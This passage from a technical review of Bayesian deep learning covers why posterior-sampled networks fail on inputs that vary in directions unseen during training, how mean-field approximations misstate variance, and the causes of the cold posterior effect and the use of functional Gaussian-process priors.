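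Izmailov and colleagues also work out what happens in a ReLU network when the value $c$ of one of these pixels becomes large. The pixel's contribution to the first layer grows in proportion to $c$, while the contribution from the rest of the image stays the same. A ReLU passes a positive multiplier straight through, so the factor $c$ carries through every layer, and the class scores approach

$$c\times g(w),$$

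where $g(w)$ depends on the weights but not on the picture. For large enough $c$, each sampled network usually picks a class without regard to the digit. (The formal proof assumes that the other weights are bounded.) The MAP solution gives the same prediction for any $c$, because it multiplies the pixel by zero.

The first HMC study tested a fully connected network on MNIST with noise of standard deviation 3 added to every pixel. A conventionally trained network still classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, while a single posterior sample classified about 20% correctly. Averaging over many samples makes up for the weakness of individual samples on clean digits, but under noise the average remained far less accurate than the conventional network. Changing the scale of the prior did not close the gap.

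The Bayesian network's inference is correct here. An independent prior with the same variance for every weight implies that a bright corner pixel would affect the label as strongly as any other pixel, in an unknown direction. The MAP solution treats inputs that never varied during training as irrelevant, which happens to be right for handwritten digits but would be wrong if one of those inputs were a warning light that had never come on.

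### Combinations of features that never vary

Pixels that are always black are easy to find and remove, but the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation, such as $x_1=x_2$ or a fixed total brightness. Suppose that every training input satisfies

$$c_1x_1+c_2x_2+\dots+c_mx_m=c_0,$$

with constants whose squares sum to one. The general proposition of Izmailov and colleagues assumes independent Gaussian priors with equal variance on the first layer's weights and biases. For each first-layer unit with incoming weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, the combination

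$$c_1w_1+c_2w_2+\dots+c_mw_m-c_0b$$

then has exactly its prior distribution after training, whereas the MAP solution sets it to zero. In a ReLU network, the Bayesian average is sensitive to how far a new input violates the equation, but the MAP prediction is not.

The proof reduces this case to the previous one. It treats the bias as a weight on a constant input, then rotates the axes of the input space so that one new axis points along the vector of coefficients. Every training input is zero on that axis. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian weights with equal variance, so the weight on the new axis satisfies the conditions of the dead-pixel lemma.

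The proposition also predicts that Bayesian networks will do poorly with small training sets. Fifty MNIST images span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions of pixel space, so the training data have no component along at least 734 directions. Even on ordinary test digits, a Bayesian network trained on 50 images reached 53.4% accuracy, against 66.4% for the MAP solution. With 100 images the accuracies were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were almost equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%. Izmailov and colleagues think the gap closes because the test images also barely vary along the directions in which the 1,000 training images barely vary.

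Convolutional networks avoid the simplest version of the problem because none of their first-layer weights is tied to a particular pixel. But their filters operate on small patches of the image, and the proposition applies to any linear equation that all the patches satisfy. Deeper in the network, if a hidden unit outputs zero on every training example, its outgoing weights also have no effect on the likelihood.

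Linear equations matter because each layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Izmailov and colleagues show that in an architecture that multiplies powers of its inputs, a product of powers that is constant across the training data also leaves weights unconstrained. So which regularities in the data have this effect depends on the architecture.

### Testing the explanation on MNIST

Izmailov and colleagues tested the proposition by projecting the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training inputs, which are directions in the input space ranked by how much the data vary along them. Along components with little or no variation, the posterior samples had almost exactly the prior's spread, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Convolutional filters showed the same pattern along the principal components of image patches. The results for components with little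 variation extend the evidence slightly beyond the proof, which covers only directions along which the data are exactly constant.

They then added noise to test digits along selected components. The two methods lost accuracy at similar rates when the noise was along the 50 components with the most variation. The MAP solution was very robust to noise along the 50 components with the least variation, but the Bayesian average was not. Both tests used the same two networks, so a general sensitivity to noise can't explain the Bayesian network's weakness.

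The explanation also accounts for some of the differences between corruptions. Noise changes an image in every direction, including those in which the training images don't vary, and it made Bayesian networks' predictions much worse. Shifting a digit sideways hardly changes which patches occur in the image, and convolutional Bayesian networks still predicted well on shifted digits.

Fog and brightness seem to cause a more specific problem because they raise the average pixel value, by 0.89 and 1.44 standard deviations on MNIST. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, everywhere in the image. If that change is large and negative, the following ReLU outputs zero at every position and the filter's information is lost. On these two corruptions, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while an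 ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

### Why heavier tails did not help

Conventionally trained networks often have a few weights much larger than a Gaussian would predict, so several researchers have proposed priors with heavier tails. Izmailov and colleagues tried Laplace priors, Student-t priors and a family that includes the Gaussian as a special case. None matched the MAP solution across all the MNIST corruptions, and all did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness changes and fog. But Student-t priors equalled or beat the MAP solution when the corruption shifted, rotated, sheared or rescaled the digit.

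The lemma explains why the shape of the prior makes little difference to dead pixels. Its proof assumes only that a dead pixel's weight is independent of the other weights under the prior, so the weight keeps its prior as its posterior, whether that prior is Laplace or Student-t. The weight is random in either case, and heavy tails make very large values more likely.

The Laplace prior that performed best on MNIST also had a larger scale, with a variance of $1/3$ compared with $1/100$ for the best Gaussian. If 100 corner pixels are set to 1, the random sum they add to each first-layer unit's input has a standard deviation of about 5.8 under this Laplace prior and 1 under the Gaussian. A prior can reduce the problem only if it treats silent directions differently from the others, and the follow-up proposes one that gives them low variance.

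### A cue that disappears after training

Shift-MNIST, a variant of MNIST, poses the opposite problem from dead pixels. Ten extra pixels reveal the class of every training image, but the test images don't contain this cue.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian average, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |

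Here the Bayesian average was more accurate than the MAP solution with both architectures, though the ensemble was more accurate still with the convolutional network. With the fully connected network, the Bayesian average gave slightly worse probabilities for the correct labels than the MAP solution did.

Izmailov and colleagues did not analyse these results in depth. Plausibly, many different networks fit the training labels, some relying on the ten pixels and others more on the digit's shape, and an average includes both kinds, whereas a single MAP solution may rely almost entirely on the easier cue. Changing the architecture had a far larger effect than averaging, and lowered the MAP solution's score by 40 points under the same kind of prior.

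Averaging over the posterior therefore hurts predictions on shifted inputs when the models it includes respond arbitrarily to irrelevant features, but it can help when some of those models use a feature that still predicts the target.

### Why ensembles behave more like MAP training

In every network of an ensemble, weight decay shrinks the weights that the training data don't constrain, so the ensemble ignores the corresponding input directions, just as a MAP solution does. Two other popular approximations also start from ordinary training. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in training, after weight decay has shrunk the unconstrained combinations. Monte Carlo dropout takes one trained network and switches off random units at each prediction.

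The robustness of these methods also comes partly from the small starting weights that most networks use. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, drawing the starting weights uniformly between $-b$ and $b$ and varying $b$ from $0.001$ to $1$. Smaller values of $b$ gave better accuracy on most corruptions of MNIST.

Sharma and colleagues' results on tabular data are consistent with this account. They trained a small network to its MAP solution, then kept most of the weights fixed and used HMC to sample only the largest. As they sampled more of the weights, accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data improved and then levelled off. On test data from a gap in the middle of one feature's range, predictions improved at first and then got worse. They sampled the smallest weights last, and these would include silent weights, since MAP training shrinks them.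 However, the experiment did not identify which weights were responsible for the decline.

The drawback of this robustness is that an ensemble can be confident without support from the data. In the linear model where the data fix only $w_1+w_2=2$, every copy trained with weight decay ends up at $w_1=w_2=1$. The data provide no information about the input $(1,-1)$, so the copies agree there only because they share the same penalty on large weights.

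### Mean-field variance in the wrong directions

Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, so it cannot represent two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that are individually uncertain but have a known sum. When the exact posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field approximation gives each weight the variance it would have if all the other weights were known. Knowing either $w_1$ or $w_2$ would determine the other, so the approximation gives both weights almost no variance.

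When the data tightly constrain the sum of two weights but not their difference, a mean-field Gaussian approximation is nearly certain about the difference too. It also overstates the uncertainty about the sum, because it leaves out the correlation that would make errors in the two weights cancel. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that such errors are general in Bayesian linear regression. When every weight has the same prior variance, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one on average over the training inputs, so if it is too small in some directions, it must be too large in others.

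The errors grow with the number of features. Suppose every training input has length 1 and all its features equal, the prior variance of each weight is 1, and there are 100 observations with a noise variance of 1. The table gives the variance of the prediction at two new inputs of length 1. The first has all its features equal, as in training. The second is at a right angle to the training inputs, with half its features positive and half negative.

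| Number of features | Familiar direction: exact | Familiar direction: mean-field | Silent direction: exact | Silent direction: mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |

The mean-field variance is the same in both directions in every row, so it can't show which input resembles the training data. With two features, the variance is far too small in the silent direction. With 1,024, it is about right there, but at the training inputs it is nearly as large as the prior variance. Odgers and colleagues prove that it converges to the prior variance as the number of features goes to infinity. The predicted mean stays correct throughout, because in linear regression the mean-field and exact posteriors have the same mean.

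These results are for linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues used a mean-field method to train two networks on the same sine-wave data. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but predictions from the network with 512-unit layers were much more uncertain than those from the network with 16-unit layers, even where there were data. They also cite Harvey and colleagues (2025), who found that the standard mean-field objective gives underconfident predictions.

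Underestimating the variance in silent directions can accidentally improve accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues found that a mean-field network classified 62.5% of MNIST digits correctly under Gaussian noise, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for the MAP solution. The mean-field approximation can't keep a general silent combination of weights at its prior variance while constraining other combinations, so it adds less randomness than the exact posterior does. Dead pixels are an exception because each of their weights is silent on its own, so an independent Gaussian can match its prior exactly.

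### Wide mean-field networks

In nonlinear networks, mean-field inference can get the mean wrong as well as the variance, as Coker and colleagues showed for wide networks. They proved that the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior as the network widens, whatever its depth. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and an odd activation function ($\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$), such as tanh.

The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer of $M$ units and no biases,

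$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x),$$

where all the weights have a prior variance of 1. Reversing the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the function unchanged if $\phi$ is odd, so the exact posterior gives both versions equal probability. The average of each $v_j$ is therefore zero, and so is the average of each $\phi(u_j\cdot x)$. The network can still have a nonzero mean prediction because the two are correlated. A mean-field approximation removes exactly this correlation, so it can fit the data only by moving the averages of the individual weights away from zero.

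That is costly in a wide network. Variational inference maximises the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior, which acts as a penalty for departing from it. For one hidden layer and $d$ input features, Coker and colleagues show that

$$\big|E[f(x)]\big|\le\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\lVert x\rVert^2/d}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}.$$

For an input with $\lVert x\rVert^2=d$ and a target of 1, an approximate posterior whose mean prediction equals the target has a KL penalty of at least 106 in a network with 10,000 units, and at least 1,061 in a network with a million. A better fit can raise the log-likelihood only by a limited amount, and that limit doesn't grow with the width. In a wide enough network, fitting the data therefore adds more to the penalty than to the log-likelihood, and the best approximation is the prior itself.

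In an experiment with two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, the mean prediction of networks wider than 1,000 units stayed within about $0.01$ of zero. Such a network is suitably uncertain far from its training data, but it is just as uncertain at the training inputs. On real datasets, tanh networks also fit worse as they became wider. The proven bounds are usually too loose to guarantee this at ordinary widths, and they weaken with more data and more layers.

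The theorem does not extend to the ReLU, which is not an odd function. Its average output is positive and varies with the input, so small changes to many weights can add up. Raising the mean of every outgoing weight by $1/\sqrt M$ adds only $1/2$ to the total KL penalty at any width, and it makes the mean prediction equal to the average activation. Coker and colleagues built a dataset whose labels follow that average, and a ReLU network with about four million hidden units fitted it. On the earlier pair of observations, an equally wide ReLU network stayed close to its prior. Across their other datasets, wider ReLU networks tended to fit the data less well, but it was unclear whether they were converging to the prior.

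## Cold posteriors and what cooling does where data are silent

The comparisons so far used the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Many researchers instead use a sharper distribution, because it often predicts better. The temperature, $T$, controls the sharpness. At $T=1$ the distribution is the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate the probability on fewer networks. The two ways to lower the temperature have different effects on weights that the data don't constrain.

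### Two kinds of tempering

A *cold posterior* raises the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)^{1/T}.$$

*Likelihood tempering* raises only the likelihood to that power:

$$p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w).$$

Both count every training example $1/T$ times, so at $T=0.01$ each example has the force of a hundred. Only the first changes the prior.

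Take a silent weight $u$ that is independent of the others, with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The likelihood doesn't involve $u$, so likelihood tempering leaves $u$ exactly at its prior, whatever the temperature. Cooling the whole posterior gives

$$p(u)^{1/T}\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{1/T}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2}{2T\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is a Gaussian with variance $T\sigma^2$. At $T=0.01$, a standard deviation of $1$ becomes $0.1$.

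The same happens to combinations of weights that the data don't constrain. In the earlier model, the two features always agree in the training data, which fix $w_1+w_2=2$, but they differ at the input $(1,-1)$. The table uses $T=0.01$.

| Distribution | Silent weight with prior variance 1 | Prediction at $(1,-1)$, prior variances 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary posterior | variance 1 | mean 1.6, variance 3.6 |
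| likelihood tempering | variance 1 | mean 1.6, variance 3.6 |
| cold posterior | variance 0.01 | mean 1.6, variance 0.036 |

Cooling cuts the variance at $(1,-1)$ a hundredfold but does not change the mean, because the mean depends only on the ratio of the two prior variances. The prediction becomes far more confident without any new evidence about which feature matters.

As $T$ approaches zero, a cold posterior shrinks to the MAP solution, while likelihood tempering keeps all the weight settings that fit the data best, in the proportions the prior gives them.

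Raising a Gaussian to a power gives another Gaussian, so with a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$, a cold posterior is the same as likelihood tempering with a prior variance of $T\sigma^2$. Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, therefore treat the two as equivalent for Gaussians. This is reasonable if the researcher retunes the prior variance at every temperature. If the prior stays fixed, the two methods can give very different predictions on inputs unlike the training data. Variational methods often reduce the weight on the KL penalty, which amounts to likelihood tempering, whereas the main sampling experiments cool the whole posterior.

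### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a network for classifying IMDB film reviews, both with a prior variance of 1. They sampled networks with a stochastic-gradient method that adds less noise at lower temperatures, then averaged the predictions of 27 networks for CIFAR-10 and 7 for IMDB.

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average's accuracy and the probabilities it assigned to the correct labels improved markedly once $T$ fell below $0.1$. The improvement lasted down to $T=0.0001$, where the average also beat a single conventionally trained network. On the film reviews, temperatures between about $0.01$ and $0.2$ worked best. At $T=1$, the Bayesian average did worse than conventional training on both datasets.

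Many researchers had already been cooling their posteriors, some unintentionally. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling papers that used temperatures below 1, one of them because a programming mistake had set $T$ to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

In their control experiment, they used small networks drawn from the prior, with one to three layers of ten ReLU units, to label artificial data. If the prior and likelihood describe how the data arose, Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average, so any advantage from cooling would have to come from a faulty sampler. The best temperature was $T=1$, meaning no cooling, for both their sampler and HMC, and the two samplers agreed closely.

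This makes sampling error a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, because networks this small are much easier to sample than a ResNet. Izmailov and colleagues point out that small batches and the missing accept-or-reject step both tend to spread the samples too widely, which a lower temperature would offset. When they ran the original code on the film reviews with its default settings, accuracy at $T=1$ was 85.5%, compared with the 81% Wenzel and colleagues had reported, though the CIFAR-10 effect did reappear.

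### The prior as the cause

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold-posterior effect, partly because networks drawn at random from it gave nearly every photograph the same few labels. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with prior variances from $0.001$ to $10$. A temperature well below 1 was best every time, so none of these variances removed the effect. At the smallest variance, the network did badly at all temperatures.

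Cooling to $T=0.01$ divides the prior variance by 100 and also counts the data 100 times. Dividing the variance alone shrinks the weights that the network needs to recognise photographs. With cooling, the extra copies of the data keep those weights from shrinking, while the weights that the data don't constrain still shrink. A smaller prior variance is therefore not a substitute for a lower temperature, and its failure doesn't rule out a fault in the prior.

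Two other tests gave mixed support. With fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, adding layers or units lowered the best temperature, as expected if a poor prior did more harm in larger networks. The prior should also matter most when there are few data. As the training set shrank, the Bayesian average at $T=1$ deteriorated faster than conventional training on the film reviews, but more slowly on CIFAR-10. Noci and colleagues (2021) later found that cooling helped more as the dataset shrank. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) interpreted this as evidence against the Gaussian prior.

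### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues had also used data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped and cropped versions of each photograph. Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with and without augmentation, using the original code and two ways of normalising the values inside the network.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
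|---|---|---|---|
| batch normalisation | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| filter response normalisation | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| batch normalisation | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| filter response normalisation | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped in both rows with augmentation and hurt in both rows without it. Their HMC experiments, which used no augmentation, are consistent with this. On the film reviews they tried six temperatures from $0.03$ to $10$, and $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and the best probabilities for the correct labels. Lower temperatures only slightly improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right.

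Augmentation has this effect because the usual implementation undercounts the data. The network has to fit many versions of each photograph, but the likelihood contains only one factor per photograph. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) showed that this softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit. A lower temperature sharpens the likelihood again. If the versions of one photograph carried as much information as ten separate photographs, the likelihood should be raised to the tenth power, which corresponds to a temperature of $0.1$.

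This explanation is incomplete for two reasons. Nabarro and colleagues (2022) built a likelihood that handles augmentation in a principled way, and cooling still helped. The highest accuracy in the table also came from using augmentation and cooling together, so switching augmentation off removes the anomaly but doesn't produce a better classifier.

### Labels cleaner than the model expects

Aitchison (2021) proposed dataset curation as a cause. The creators of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 often keep an image only if several people agree on its label. If one person would label an image "cat" with probability $p$, three people choosing independently would all do so with probability $p^3$. The appropriate likelihood for the agreed label is then the usual one cubed, which corresponds to $T=1/3$.

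Izmailov and colleagues found no benefit from cooling on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, even though the images were just as curated, which counts against curation as the main cause. Pitas and Arbel report that curation explains only part of the effect. They also describe experiments in which Noci and colleagues produced the effect separately by augmentation, by selecting easy examples and by choosing a bad prior, so a single cause seems unlikely.

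Adlam and colleagues (2020) and Kapoor and colleagues argued more generally that Bayesian classifiers overestimate how noisy the labels are. In regression, a researcher who trusts the labels can reduce the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The standard likelihood for classification has no such setting, so a network can treat a correctly labelled training photograph as probably mislabelled. Lowering the temperature of the likelihood has a similar effect to reducing $\sigma^2$.

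Augmentation, curation and label noise are faults in the likelihood. Fixing any of them changes how closely the network should fit the training labels but leaves the conditional prior unchanged. If they explain the whole cold posterior effect, the advantage of cooling on ordinary test images is not evidence that the prior extrapolates badly.

### Underfitting and confident priors

In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) connects these explanations with a theorem that a wrong prior or likelihood makes cooling helpful only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. A model can be badly wrong without underfitting, so the prior isn't necessarily right when cooling doesn't help.

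Zhang also shows that tempered posteriors are valid Bayesian posteriors for some other prior and likelihood. Wilson and Izmailov had argued that a change to the likelihood could account for cooling, but Wenzel and colleagues replied that the argument was wrong. The difficulty is that probabilities raised to a power no longer sum to one. With two classes and $T=0.5$, probabilities of $0.7$ and $0.3$ become $0.49$ and $0.09$, which sum to $0.58$.

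One can restore the sum by dividing by it and moving it into the prior. For one training input $x$, let

$$Z(x,w)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}.$$

The sharpened likelihood equals a proper likelihood, $p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}/Z(x,w)$, multiplied by $Z(x,w)$. The product of the $Z(x,w)$ factors over the training inputs becomes part of the prior. This product doesn't depend on the labels, and it favours networks that make confident predictions. At $T=0.5$, $Z$ is $0.5$ for a network that gives both classes a probability of $0.5$, and $0.82$ for one that gives them $0.9$ and $0.1$.

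Marek and colleagues asked whether a prior that favours confidence could replace cooling. They first showed that a wider Gaussian prior is not enough. Increasing the variance made ResNets drawn from the prior more confident, but at $T=1$ the trained networks had low confidence at every variance. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence on the training images even when networks drawn from the prior had confidence close to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

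Their alternative starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to a list of class probabilities $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$ in proportion to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\hat y_k^{\,\alpha-1}.$$

Values of $\alpha$ below 1 favour confident predictions. With two classes and $\alpha=0.5$, the expression is $2$ when both probabilities are one half and about $10$ when they are $0.99$ and $0.01$. It grows without limit as a prediction approaches certainty. Because weights can be arbitrarily large, applying the expression directly to them gives a posterior whose total probability is infinite. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this with an approximation that matched the accuracy of a cold posterior, but Marek and colleagues show that this approximation also changes the likelihood.

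The proposed fix, a prior called DirClip, caps the density. At $T=1$ it performs nearly as well as a cold posterior, although the sampler sometimes has to start from a trained network to remain stable. A second prior reproduces a cold likelihood exactly in the limit of low temperature, but it has so many separate peaks that sampling from it directly is almost impossible.

DirClip depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training inputs. If $p(w)$ is the original weight prior and $g$ is the new factor, the joint prior over function values becomes proportional to

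$$p(f_*\mid f_X)\,p(f_X)\,g(f_X),$$

so the conditional prior $p(f_*\mid f_X)$ is the same as before. The weights on MNIST's black corner pixels would keep their full prior variance under DirClip, whereas a cold posterior shrinks them. Two methods with nearly the same accuracy on clean test images can therefore respond very differently to noise in the corners.

### Cooling in agents that explore

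van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested cooling in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Their agents used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action in each situation. Before each batch of training, the agent drew one network from the posterior and then took the actions that this network rated highest. In situations it had never met, its choices depended heavily on the prior. One might expect cooling to hurt, because an agent with too little uncertainty can stop exploring before it finds the best action.

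Lower temperatures instead brought higher scores in four simplified Atari games, even in the one for which the researchers had tuned the settings at $T=1$. Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, gave a similar result. At $T=0$ the agent still consisted of ten separately trained networks, so it kept some variety without any posterior sampling. The experiments used no data augmentation, which confirms that the effect does not require it.

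The prior was at least partly responsible, because a better one gave some of the same improvement as cooling. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation improved the scores at $T=1$, and a prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks almost closed the gap in three games. Neither change made much difference at $T=0$.

The likelihood also wrongly assumed that the errors in the agent's reward estimates were Gaussian. Statistical tests rejected this in all 19 environments examined. With a likelihood fitted to the observed errors, the agent did better at $T=1$ than at $T=0$ in three of the four games and learned nothing in the fourth. But all these agents scored much lower than those with only a better prior. The more accurate likelihood removed the advantage of cooling but made the networks harder to train.

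### Finite data and approximate inference

The effect might also arise because Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good predictions from a finite dataset when the model is wrong. Pitas and Arbel use PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected error on new data by the training error plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The bounds contain a temperature that need not be 1. On three regression datasets and MNIST, one such bound closely followed the test error as the temperature changed. But computing it requires knowing the true data distribution, so it can't be used to choose a temperature in practice. The approximate posterior in these experiments also has the same variance in every direction around the trained weights, whether or not the data constrain that direction.

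With enough data, the temperature should stop mattering for ordinary predictions. Van der Vaart and colleagues cite a theorem by McLatchie and colleagues (2024) that, under several conditions, tempering doesn't affect predictive performance in large samples. But a silent weight's variance in a cold posterior is $T\sigma^2$ however many observations there are, so the temperature continues to affect any prediction that involves that weight.

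Odgers and colleagues found that a mean-field approximation can cause the cold posterior effect even when nothing is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the data. As the previous section explained, this approximation overstates the uncertainty of predictions near the training data. In Bayesian linear regression, cooling multiplies the approximation's variance by $T$ in every direction without changing its mean, so a well-chosen temperature can correct the error.

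That temperature is wrong for other directions. In the earlier example with two equal features and 100 observations, the mean-field variance is about twice the exact variance for familiar inputs, so matching the exact posterior takes $T\approx0.5$. For silent inputs it is about a fiftieth of the exact variance, so matching takes $T\approx51$. With 1,024 features, the two temperatures are about $0.011$ and $1.1$. Odgers and colleagues confirm in experiments that a cold approximation does better on inputs like the training data, while a warm one ($T>1$) does better on inputs unlike them. Tuning the temperature on an ordinary test set would therefore make such a model overconfident in silent directions.

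In wide networks, mean-field inference can also produce a predicted mean that doesn't respond to the data. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) calculate whether likelihood tempering can restore that response in a linear network with one hidden layer of $M$ units. They lower the temperature as the network widens, setting $T=\tau/M^c$ for constants $\tau$ and $c$. The predicted mean begins to respond to the data at $c=1/2$, but the variance doesn't change until $c=1$. By then the mean has overshot the exact posterior mean and equals the least-squares fit, which ignores the prior.

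In their simulated example, the exact posterior had a mean of $1.03$ and a variance of $0.25$ at the test input. With $c=1/2$ and the right $\tau$, very wide networks recovered the mean, but the variance stayed near its prior value of $0.5$. With $c=1$ they recovered the variance, but the mean was $2.05$. No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance. The calculation covers only likelihood tempering, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave cooling the whole posterior for later work.

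### Cooling under covariate shift

Sampled posteriors do badly on noisy images because the noise is multiplied by random weights that the training data don't constrain. Cooling should help by shrinking those weights. Suppose 100 corner pixels receive noise of standard deviation $3$ and their weights have a prior variance of $1/100$. The noise then adds a random amount with standard deviation $3$ to the input of each first-layer unit. This standard deviation falls to $0.3$ at $T=0.01$ and to about $0.09$ at $T=0.001$.

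The first HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues supports this. On MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, a fully connected network sampled at $T=0.001$ was about as accurate as a conventionally trained one. Izmailov and colleagues expected lower temperatures to improve robustness on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs too.

In their follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues tested this and found much less benefit. On MNIST, they compared a posterior sampled at $T=0.01$ with the ordinary one on many kinds of corruption. Cooling improved accuracy on some kinds of noise, reduced it on brightened digits and digits with a stripe, and made no significant difference on average. On CIFAR-10, cooling again helped with noise, but it improved accuracy only marginally across all corruptions and significantly reduced it on clean photographs. In a further test on MNIST with temperatures of $0.1$, $0.01$ and $0.001$, the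 two lowest helped with Gaussian noise, but none helped much with other corruptions.

Cooling shrinks the variance of the weights that the data don't constrain, and it reduced the failures on noise. This is good evidence that the variance causes some of those failures. But cooling also changes the constrained weights, so the gains on noise don't show which temperature suits them. Likelihood tempering would separate the two effects. With exact inference, it would leave the corner weights at their prior, so the network should remain sensitive to noise in the corner pixels.

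The losses on brightness and stripes are harder to explain. As the temperature approaches zero, the samples should approach MAP solutions, and with a Gaussian prior, a MAP solution was more accurate than the ordinary posterior on every MNIST corruption. So either accuracy must fall before it rises as the temperature drops, or the sampler must have done poorly at $T=0.01$. The second is possible, because low temperatures require much smaller steps and the study ran a single chain of 100 iterations.

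Cooling could do more harm where several cues fit the training labels, because it reduces the variety of networks in the average. On Shift-MNIST, the convolutional Bayesian average was more accurate than the MAP solution when the ten revealing pixels were absent. The MAP solution is the zero-temperature limit of a cold posterior, so enough cooling would remove that advantage.

When two distinct hypotheses fit the data equally well, cooling the whole posterior raises their prior odds to the power $1/T$. If the delivery robot's prior favours one of its two possible goals by four to one, likelihood tempering leaves those odds unchanged. Cooling the whole posterior to $T=0.1$ raises them to $4^{10}$, about a million to one, even though the robot has never seen a building where the desk and the sign are apart.

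## Priors stated directly over functions

Changing the temperature or the shape of a weight prior affects extrapolation only indirectly. Few people know what variance a weight in the third layer should have, but an engineer may know that a signal repeats every year or that similar inputs should have similar outputs. Several groups have therefore tried to write the prior as a Gaussian process and make the network approximate it. The engineer can then express this knowledge through the kernel, for example by setting its length scale, which controls how quickly the function varies.

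Such a prior can distinguish features that an ordinary weight prior treats alike. In the earlier example, two features always agree in the training data, which consist of one noise-free example at $(1,1)$ with label $2$. A squared-exponential kernel can have a separate length scale for each feature. If the second feature's length scale is $10$, the function hardly changes with that feature, and the predicted mean at $(1,-1)$ is $1.96$. With a length scale of $1$, the predicted mean is $0.27$. A designer who knows that the second feature is nearly irrelevant can therefore build this into the prior by giving that feature a long length scale.

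Researchers have tried to make a network follow such a prior either by tuning the network before inference until its random functions resemble the Gaussian process, or by penalising departures from the Gaussian process during inference.

### Tuning the network before training

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, tune the weight prior without using any labels. They repeat four steps:

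1. Choose a finite set of inputs, called *measurement points*. Some are training inputs, and the rest come at random from the input region.
2. Draw functions from the target Gaussian process and from the network's current prior, and record their values at those points.
3. Estimate the distance between the two distributions of values.
4. Adjust the weight prior to reduce the distance.

They then keep the tuned prior fixed and sample the posterior in the usual way.

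The distance they use is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the values from one distribution to turn it into the other. It also equals

$$\sup_{\phi}\;E_{\text{GP}}[\phi(f)]-E_{\text{network}}[\phi(f)],$$

where $\phi$ gives each function a score that can't change by more than the function values do. Tran and colleagues train a small second network to find the scores that best separate the two distributions. This requires only samples, which is essential because nobody can write down the probability density of a deep network's function values.

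The simplest of the tuned weight priors has one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. A more flexible version puts distributions on those variances. The most flexible uses a normalizing flow, a series of invertible transformations that can make the weights dependent on one another. The flow's number of settings grows with the size of the network, so it was used only for fully connected networks.

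With one variance per layer, the tuned prior still treats all input features alike, so no amount of tuning could make it reproduce the kernel above, which has length scales of $10$ and $1$. A normalizing flow could in principle reproduce it.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 64 noisy observations of a one-dimensional function, with a gap in the middle. Standard weight priors gave overconfident predictions in the gap, while the tuned priors kept the amplitude and length scale of the target. The test was favourable to the method, though, because the true function was itself drawn from a Gaussian process with known settings.

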